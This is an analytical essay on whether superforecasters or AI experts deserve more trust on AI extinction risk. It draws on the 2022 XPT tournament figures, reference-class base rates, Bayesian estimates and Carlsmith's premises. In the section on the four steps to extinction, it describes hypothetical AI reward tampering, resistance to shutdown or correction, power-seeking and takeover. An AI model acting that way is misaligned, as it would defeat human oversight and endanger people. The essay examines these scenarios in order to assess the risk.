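# Does AI's novelty favor domain experts, generalist forecasters or neither on extinction risk?

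## What do the two groups say about extinction, and why does novelty matter?

People who study AI or its dangers tend to give a higher chance that AI will cause human extinction than generalist forecasters do. The fullest comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organization that studies how to make better predictions, ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Nobody can check either figure in time for the answer to be useful, so a reader who wants a number has to decide which group to rely on, if either. AI's lack of close precedents affects that choice, but people disagree about how.

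### Who the forecasters are, and how they forecast

A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped organize the XPT. Tournament questions are mostly about politics and economics, such as whether a government will fall by March, and look up to about two years ahead. Forecasters can earn a top record on them without knowing anything about AI.

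Here, an AI expert is someone chosen for knowledge of AI or of AI risk. The term covers both an engineer who trains models and a researcher who has spent a decade on arguments about losing control of them, and it isn't obvious that they have the same expertise.

A kitchen renovation can illustrate a few recurring terms. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and the owner checks how the last forty kitchens in the neighborhood went. Those forty jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases in which the owner places the new job. If thirty of them ran late, the base rate of lateness, meaning how often it occurred in the reference class, is 75%. Forecasting from that record is called taking the outside view. The builder will more likely take the inside view and reason from a causal account of this particular job: the cabinets have arrived, the electrician comes on Tuesday,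 and the walls are sound. Someone who knows the house may well be right even if most past jobs went differently. The base rate also depends on which jobs the owner counts, since kitchens in very old houses may run late far more often than kitchens in general. To decide whether to believe the builder's percentages, the owner needs to know about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the builder is well calibrated, about 80% of the jobs called 80% likely to finish on time will have done so.

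### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants. FRI's early posts give different splits between the two groups. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote its account of the AI results, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, in a later post, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The 80 experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. The expert forecast that people cite from this tournament on extinction from AI is the median of 29 people's answers.

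The experts were also not a representative sample of their professions. Two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could choose only from people who volunteered. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives unusual attention to extinction risks, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the report that readers discussed under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who already found the subject worth months of their time, which would raise the expert median by an unknown amount.

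Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. FRI then put them in teams to discuss the questions and agree on a team forecast. Each team had to write up the strongest case for its median, the reasoning behind higher and lower figures it found plausible, and its members' main remaining disagreements. The process had four stages, and FRI offered prizes for good rationales.

Rewarding accuracy is harder when a question resolves in 2100, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions of others came closest scored best. The hope is that people who work hard at a question will reach similar answers. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and within both groups the high scorers gave lower risk figures. Among the top-scoring fifth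 of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. This is weak support for the low estimates, because the top fifth was only five people. As Hadshar notes, the superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts' views. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, and that alone could produce the result.

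### What they forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for AI as the cause:

| Event | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
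| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts shrinks at longer horizons. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 (one in 5,000 against one in a million), about 37 times by 2050 and about eight times by 2100. Dividing each group's 2100 extinction median by its catastrophe median gives roughly 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. This is crude, since medians of separate questions don't combine into a proper conditional probability, but it suggests that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will kill people on a vast scale at all, and much less about how likely such a disaster would be to kill everyone.

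Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain some of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or a transformation just as profound. Among those who answered, superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold gap. For extinction by 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%, a gap of a little over twofold. However, only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

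Some of the gap may have little to do with AI in particular. The median expert across all fields gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war in percentage points, but people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Perhaps a general sense of how fragile the world is influences all of these answers.

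In their written rationales, forecasters who defended low figures pointed to the logistical difficulty of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little incentive to hunt down, and to the likelihood that humans would fight back. Teams on the other side listed routes such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of the forecasting exercise, emphasizes this weakness, arguing that the forecasters had no quantitative model of what happens once powerful AI exists and mostly speculated as other people do.

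### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to the same essay. Three quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1%, and the lowest quarter were so close to zero that the plot doesn't show the difference. The groups overlap, since at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower number than the median superforecaster. A reader who decides to trust the AI experts still has to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of almost fifty, even within the middle half.

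Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, looked at all 163 participants who answered the question on AI extinction, whatever their field. Seven entered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable, since no one can be infinitely certain that humans will survive, but supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". With the zeros left out, Grilo's annual rates imply a risk of AI extinction by 2100 of about one in a million at the 5th percentile of participants and about 37% at the 95th.

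People may also be bad at putting numbers on very small chances. In a survey of the public alongside the XPT, respondents who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect would be weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely enough, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups.

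Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were patiently weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The evidence they cite for this concerns only the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

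The table records what the two groups thought before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Both groups, superforecasters especially, underestimated AI progress on the questions that have resolved since, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Where novelty comes in

The choice between the groups has become more pressing. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford also reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable", while adding that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. In November Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of being dead, enslaved or otherwise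 unable to live normally within a year because of misaligned AI at about 20%, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. That outcome is broader than extinction. Other estimates are much lower. Harford cites a project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems do the forecasting, that puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%.

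Novelty, the degree to which an event lacks close precedents, matters here because it affects what each group can offer. Coin tosses have plenty of precedents, and car accidents have enough for insurers to tolerate the error in their estimates. Political upheavals are harder to forecast because sensible people may compare them with different past cases. Human extinction caused by AI is far more novel than anything superforecasters have been scored on or AI experts have seen happen. In the kitchen example, the owner could consult forty past jobs and the builder had worked on many of them, but there is no such record or experience for AI extinction.

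People draw three conclusions from AI's novelty. Some think it favors specialists, because without a record of similar cases, the best basis for a forecast is an understanding of how the technology works. Others think it favors generalists, because good forecasting habits carry over to unfamiliar problems, while specialists tend to trust their own theories too much. Still others think it favors neither group, because expert intuition and base rates are equally untested on an event unlike any before, and nobody has yet earned special trust on the question.

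## Can base rates be used for an event that has never happened?

People sometimes make good estimates of the chance of something that has never happened. The case for trusting specialists therefore goes too far when it starts from the claim that base rates are useless here because no technology has ever driven humanity extinct. At least one researcher has worked through the possible base rates for AI extinction in detail, but the resulting figures range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, largely because someone has to decide which past cases count.

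### The reference class problem

The owner waiting for a new kitchen could look at forty past jobs in the neighborhood, thirty of which ran late. Suppose that twelve of the forty were in very old houses, and ten of those ran late. This house is also very old, so perhaps the chance of a delay is 83% rather than 75%. But this builder did three of the twelve, and only one was late, which suggests 33%. If we add that the work starts in November and involves moving a gas line, no past job matches. Enough detail makes any event unique and leaves it without a base rate, but too little detail brings in many past cases that are mostly irrelevant.

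Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek argues that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including the subjectivist one, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster who says that 3% is just how confident they feel still needs a reason to feel 3% confident and not 0.3%, and that reason will usually involve a comparison with something else. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence.

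Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small across many simultaneous predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can be wrong about one driver and still do well across ten thousand. Extinction from AI is an individual case, so this approach doesn't help with it.

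### Grexit, asteroids and AI

Tetlock thinks that even very unusual events have usable reference classes. One of his examples is Grexit, Greece's possible exit from the euro. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but a forecaster could treat Grexit as a negotiation that might fail, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened many times. Tetlock defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

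In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that base rates can be used for AI extinction. (They also doubt that track records can identify the right forecasters, or that governments should act on such numbers.) People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters are mainly unsure whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on either question. The Grexit classes are better in this respect because Greek negotiators really could have walked out, as other negotiators have. It is much less clear that an AI would displace people the way people displaced mammoths.

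Still, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference from Grexit is a matter of degree. This concession is important because if reference classes only become less informative as events become more novel, then even a bad class carries some information, and the question is how much.

Their own example of an extinction risk that people can estimate is an asteroid impact. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics then indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse. So people can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened if they can dependably link it to smaller events that have.

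Freitas-Groff tried the equivalent for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, fitting several statistical curves to the number of deaths in a database of AI incidents and extending them to eight billion. None of the curves passed a test of fit. In one result, the yearly chance of AI killing everyone was higher than the chance of any AI company doing so over its whole lifetime, which makes no sense. Freitas-Groff attributes this to a fluke of the fitting. The database held at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed anyone, and no physical theory of AI accidents links a fatal car crash to human extinction.

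### What the candidate classes give

The incident data were only one part of the exercise. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible comparisons for superhuman AI and worked out how often each one ended in extinction, or in the nearest equivalent. These are the figures for the first fifty years after such an AI appears:

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
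|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

The comparison with a newly dominant species gives the highest figures. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) and 67% of the genera died out soon after humans arrived. Taken alone, that would imply at least a 50% chance of human extinction. But humans are only one of several clever species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has caused widespread extinctions. Averaging the human toll over the eight living species of great ape lowers the 50% to 6.25%, and averaging it over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. Which figure applies depends on whether superhuman AI would be more like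 a second humanity or more like another primate, and we can't learn that from fossils.

The comparison with megafauna is also doubtful because humans killed off animals by hunting them, spreading disease and taking over habitat, and some of those routes may have no counterpart in AI. Humans also get to design AI, whereas the animals had no such control over humans. However, the extinction record may be relevant to worries about a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because between 62% and 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived abruptly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

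Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, give the lowest figures, the highest of which is about 1 in 1,800 over fifty years. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and an AI could be trying to do it. The figures could also be too high, because there is evidence that asteroids can cause mass extinctions but no such evidence yet for superhuman AI.

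Product defects are the weakest of the four reference classes. The highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years, and the lowest is a rough chance of dying from recalled meat. Freitas-Groff includes the class because some people find it natural but gives it little weight. That seems right, because a faulty seat belt has little in common with a loss of control over superhuman AI, even if both can be called defects.

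Averaging the estimates gives an overall arithmetic mean of 3.75% and an overall geometric mean of 0.03%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while the geometric mean gives much more weight to the tiny ones. Both are reasonable ways to combine estimates, but the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of over 100. The 2022 medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts both fall between the two averages. The comparison is loose, since forecasters in the tournament also had to allow for the possibility that superhuman AI never arrives, but it is enough to show that we can't use base rates of this kind to determine which group is right.

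Freitas-Groff thinks the reference classes are still useful. Most don't support a probability of extinction above 50%, and most don't support treating the risk as vanishingly small either. Someone who puts extinction at 60% has to rely almost entirely on the comparison with mammoths, and someone who puts it at one in a million has to rely on the one with exploding stars. Freitas-Groff was surprised that the same exercise gave much higher figures, from 5% to 60%, for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, and by that measure humanity is considerably more likely to lose control of the world than to die out.

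### Estimating a rate from zero events

The most obvious reference class for AI is earlier inventions. From Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff selected those for which one could imagine a path to something like extinction. None of them led to that outcome, so the observed frequency is zero. This is a poor estimate, because a short run of safe inventions doesn't prove that the next one is safe. The usual remedy is to start with a distribution over possible values of the unknown probability and update it using the historical record.

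Let *p* be the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, and assume that *p* is the same for every invention on the list. Before looking at the record, Freitas-Groff gives *p* a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. Its density is proportional to

*p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2).

This is the Jeffreys prior, a common default for people who want to assume as little as possible. Its average is one half, and it puts much of its weight close to 0 and close to 1. If *n* inventions have come along without causing extinction, the probability of that record for a given *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the two gives a new density proportional to

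*p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1/2),

which is a Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5) distribution. The mean of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the estimated chance for the next threatening invention is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Seven harmless inventions give 0.5/8, or 6.25%. Eighty-one give 0.5/82, or 0.61%.

Those two counts are close to the ones behind Freitas-Groff's range. The published estimates all come from the same history, with 6.3% corresponding to slightly under 7 cases, 5% to 9 and 0.61% to 81. Counting every threatening invention separately gives 81, and grouping them into distinct categories gives 9. The lowest count comes from estimating the share of today's emerging technologies that sound like extinction threats and assuming that a similar share of past ones would have. The estimate depends on dozens of small decisions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether to count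 the hydrogen bomb as a new threat or as a bigger version of the atomic bomb.

The formula can also be used to find how many threatening inventions a person would have to count to reach a given probability. The AI experts' median of 3% requires about 16, and the superforecasters' 0.38% requires about 131. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of technological history, use the same prior and formula, and still differ as much as the two groups do because they disagree about which inventions to count separately.

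The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 11% after seven cases. A more skeptical person might start with a Beta(0.01, 1) distribution, whose average is about 1%, and get about 0.12% after the same seven cases. Because the data contain no extinctions, they can only lower the estimate from its starting point. Freitas-Groff accepts this and suggests reading the results as something like an upper bound, since the calculation starts from an average of one half and ignores everything else people know, such as how long humanity has already lasted.

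The record of past inventions gives only a weak upper bound on *p*, the chance that an invention causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff also calculates how high *p* could be before a record of *n* inventions without an extinction had only a 1-in-100 chance of occurring. The formula is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which gives 5.5% for 81 inventions but about 48% for seven, so seven safe inventions barely rule out a 50% chance of extinction from each. The record also has a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to compile a list that included a human extinction. People dispute how much this should discount the record, but it can't make the record more reassuring.

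### The quarrel over the outside view

The formula treats each invention as another random draw from the same group. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, have been arguing since at least 2005 about whether AI belongs to any group that people have experience with.

Both sides agree that the outside view does well on ordinary tasks. In one experiment, people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete essays ten days early but completed them one day early. When asked how such tasks had gone in the past, they answered "one day before," an accurate forecast that they hadn't used.

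In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2005) wanted to apply this lesson to the arrival of AI. He proposed a reference class for unprecedented events, made up of all the cases in which somebody predicted something that they said was unlike anything before it. One could then count how often the predicted thing happened and how long it took, though Hanson did not do the count himself. The idea is clever because it would turn claims of novelty into evidence. If most such predictions had failed, then insisting that AI is unprecedented would be a reason to expect less of it.

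Yudkowsky (2005), in a message of the same title, answered that a class somebody makes up after asking the question isn't an outside view. He argued that one could just as well use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the members of Hanson's class, so whoever compiled it would have to rely on memory, and would tend to remember the successes or failures that fit their thesis. Yudkowsky thought a real outside view means looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Hanson replied that this standard was too strict, because detailed reasoning about a particular case is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it, much as simple linear models often beat experts' intuition.

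The dispute resumed a few years later, with more people disagreeing about which past events to compare advanced AI with. Hanson had classed it with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated a doubling time of one or two weeks for the next era. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he conceded that these transitions become more speculative the further back one looks. A blogger known as taw classed the same prediction with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, offered a third class, containing the origin of life and the origin of human design, and called the exchange "reference class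 tennis." Whatever happens, one of them can say afterward that it resembled the examples in their class.

Yudkowsky suggests in that post that an outside view is trustworthy when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. A student's late essays meet this test because they are much alike, whereas agriculture, industry and self-improving AI have little in common. By that standard, none of Freitas-Groff's classes can supply a trustworthy base rate, and the mammoths and the atomic bomb are only analogies.

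Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a statistic, and that the two views differ in degree. Both sides use abstractions, and he wanted to know how well grounded each one is and how it has performed elsewhere, including Yudkowsky's favorites, "intelligence" and "self-improving." That seems fair. Yudkowsky's test gives good grounds for distrusting a base rate but doesn't supply anything better. His alternative was to reason about causes and settle for "weak, vague predictions," and such forecasts have no obvious record of success on unprecedented events either.

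Freitas-Groff has a more practical reply to the charge of reference class tennis. Even among many classes, some are more plausible than others, and listing them all shows which comparison each side depends on. This works as long as people treat the classes as a starting point, but less well when someone takes the base rate from a single class as the final estimate.

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "outside view." The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he changed his mind after noticing what they used the term for. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists the methods he had heard people describe that way, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to surveys, correcting for a suspected bias by an amount that feels right, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced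 AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He objects that the other methods get credit that reference class forecasting earned in experiments, and he would like people to drop the phrase and say what they are doing.

One reader answered that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", but nobody proposes giving up those words. Another thought that the two labels still mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice very sensible but stood by the original. The milder version is enough for comparing superforecasters with AI experts. A superforecaster who calls AI extinction unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted something or may only find the idea weird, and any support from the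 experiments would apply only to the count.

### The comparisons forecasters made in 2022

Hadshar's summary of the XPT teams' reasoning contains many comparisons, but the ones it quotes rarely include a count. One team called extinction very unlikely even on the broadest reading of the base rate, but didn't give the rate. Another supported the argument about remote populations by noting that humans don't try to exterminate raccoons. Like the mammoth comparison, this one involves a newly dominant species, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Forecasters with higher estimates tended to extend trends, such as the growth in computing over the previous 78 years.

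The reference class of past AI hype seems to have mattered a great deal. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, recalled that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey found this understandable, because anyone who had followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. Industries rarely switch quickly from overselling their progress to underselling it, but McCluskey believed the AI industry had, and couldn't get colleagues to look closely enough at the technology to see why. McCluskey guessed that around half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become.

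Hanson had made a similar comparison. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he thought that, on an outside view, the AI boom then under way didn't look different from previous ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century off.

Past hype is a real reference class, but it has the same weakness as the list of inventions, because the estimate depends on what is counted. Historians usually count two earlier AI booms that ended in a slump, one in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s. With *n* = 2, the formula gives a 17% chance that the next boom will fulfill its promise, which is too high to dismiss. Counting every failed prediction by every enthusiast instead brings the chance close to zero. A class made up entirely of failures also provides no example of a success, so someone has to examine the technology to judge whether the current boom is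 different. The superforecasters' larger underestimates of AI progress suggest that the comparison with past hype misled them about how capable AI would become, but they don't show what very capable AI would do.

### If AI is a normal technology

The discussion so far has assumed that AI is unusually novel, which some people deny. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology," comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, as organizations slowly learn to use it, and with people remaining in control. This view is consistent with their claim that AI extinction has no reference class, because AI can have many precedents as a technology even though human extinction has none.

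If AI resembles earlier technologies, the argument that its novelty favors specialists starts from a false premise. The most relevant knowledge would be about how those technologies spread, how accidents happened and how regulators responded, so an economic historian might have more to offer than someone who trains models. Generalist forecasters who are used to slow-moving institutions would also seem well placed.

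Even if AI is a normal technology, counting past technologies doesn't give a tiny probability of extinction. A list of 24 technologies on the scale of electricity, none of which ended humanity, gives 0.5/25, or 2%, which is closer to the AI experts' median than to the superforecasters'. Adding thousands of lesser inventions would lower the figure, but most of those never threatened anyone. The normal-technology view is reassuring because of its explanation for why things would go well, which is that adoption is slow and people keep control while it happens. That explanation is a causal story about AI in particular, so even people who deny that AI is novel rely on an inside view.

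## Why would an unprecedented technology favor specialists, and which ones?

If the owner of the old house had no record of past kitchens to consult, they would probably ask the builder, who at least knows how a kitchen goes together. The case for trusting AI experts on extinction is similar:

1. Generalist forecasters owe much of their accuracy to choosing and adjusting base rates well.
2. AI extinction has no good base rate.
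3. A forecast of it therefore has to rely on a causal understanding of what AI will be able to do and how it will behave.
4. AI specialists have more of that understanding than generalists do.
5. So specialists' forecasts of AI extinction deserve more weight.

The second premise is roughly true, since the candidate reference classes lead to such different estimates. The first is only partly true. Good forecasters also revise their estimates often and weigh conflicting arguments, so they may keep some of their advantage without base rates. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because specialists can know far more about AI than anyone else without knowing much about how humanity might go extinct.

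### Three reasons to prefer specialists

Commenters on Hadshar's Effective Altruism Forum post about the XPT debated the fourth premise. One pointed out that superforecasters had beaten the CIA despite the agency's expertise in geopolitics, and asked why the AI experts had failed to convince the superforecasters. Another gave three reasons why expertise might matter more with AI.

The commenter argued that expertise matters more for forecasting AI than politics, partly because everybody grows up hearing about politics, so even non-experts have a passable idea of how governments behave. Few people had similar exposure to AI until about a year before the discussion, and the news still rarely covered technical safety. Political events also have fairly clear reference classes, which experts and non-experts can both use, while AI has weaker ones. The commenter's last reason was that AI is technical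 and the forecast concerns systems that nobody has built yet, whereas politics will change but keep its basic elements.

Background knowledge is a strong reason to favor specialists over a typical newspaper reader, but a weaker one to favor them over superforecasters who had spent four months on the subject, some of them in teams with AI experts. The last reason may also count against specialists, since they have no experience with unbuilt systems either.

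Still, working alongside experts doesn't guarantee learning from them. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who was more worried than most, described a colleague who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed the colleague to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, and the colleague came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that other obstacles of this kind never came up. The tournament had 59 questions, and discussion of each was thin. However, McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI risk that was new to McCluskey, which is some evidence against the view that the experts had a store of relevant knowledge.

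### Four steps to extinction

For AI to cause extinction in the way people usually worry about, it has to become capable enough, pursue goals its makers didn't intend, overpower the people and institutions that try to stop it, and leave almost nobody alive. Forecasting these steps takes different kinds of knowledge, as the XPT teams' arguments show.

AI researchers have the clearest advantage in predicting how capable AI will become. Some teams thought that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from training with more data and computing power, might fail, and that human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Others pointed to GPT-3, a language model that could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. Judging which argument is stronger takes technical knowledge. But progress also depends on investment, chips and electricity, so economists can help with the forecast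 too.

Whether AI will pursue unintended goals is a more specialized question. One team's AI expert argued that a system trained to maximize a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to shut the system down or change it, and the system could protect its reward only by stopping them. Another team thought it unlikely that all AIs would have "ill intent," which would be a sensible claim about people, but the expert's argument doesn't require ill intent. The specialist seems to have understood something that a generalist could easily miss. The relevant specialists are those who study how training shapes a system's behavior, which many people who build AI products don't do.

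To judge whether AI could overpower human institutions, a forecaster needs to know about armies, computer security and politics. One team listed the countries whose armed forces might try to thwart a hostile AI, including the United States, Russia, China and India. One forecaster saw no reason to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make faster decisions useless. Another team replied that militaries are looking for ways to respond more quickly to a suspected attack. A retired officer could probably settle more of these questions than a machine learning engineer could.

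Whether everyone would die is a question for epidemiologists, ecologists and people who understand logistics. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes without outside contact. The XPT counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Other forecasters imagined an AI killing people as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding or by cooling the planet to suit its computers. Such changes would reach the Sahara without the AI having to hunt people down, but judging whether they are feasible takes knowledge of chemistry and energy more than of AI.

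### Is it really a forecast about conflict?

One commenter under Hadshar's account used the later steps to argue for the superforecasters. The commenter wrote that extinction from a rogue AI requires some kind of war or struggle, so the forecast is at least partly geopolitical, while AI experts are experts in software. The commenter would trust them about the next language model, but not about whether an AI could build all-powerful nanomachines and take over the planet in a month.

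A reviewer of a well-known report on AI risk suggested that rival powers might hold in check a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, as they do China. In the reviewer's view, they manage this even though China has goals that many people object to, the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military.

Defenders of the specialists can answer that forecasting a conflict requires knowing what each side can do. States have roughly human abilities and need years to raise and train new soldiers, while an AI system could copy itself wherever it found enough computers. Someone who pictures an unusually clever chatbot will give humanity better odds than someone who expects a system that outthinks every general, even if they agree about military history. There may also be little conflict. Several XPT teams expected people to hand over important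 systems willingly because AI would run them more efficiently.

Some XPT forecasters answered the logistical objection by arguing that a very capable AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of. They may be right, but no specialist has studied those technologies. Their answer shows that generalists need some view of AI to forecast the later steps toward extinction, but it doesn't show that knowing about AI is enough. AI experts have a good claim to extra weight on how capable AI becomes and what goals it pursues, and a much weaker one on the later steps.

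### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

If superforecasters give low figures because they don't understand AI, their estimates should be low on the technical steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report that broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and multiplied their probabilities. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, then had some of them forecast each premise. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with his. Each premise in the table assumes that the ones above it are true.

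| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
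| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as forecast directly by the superforecasters | 5% | 1% |

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

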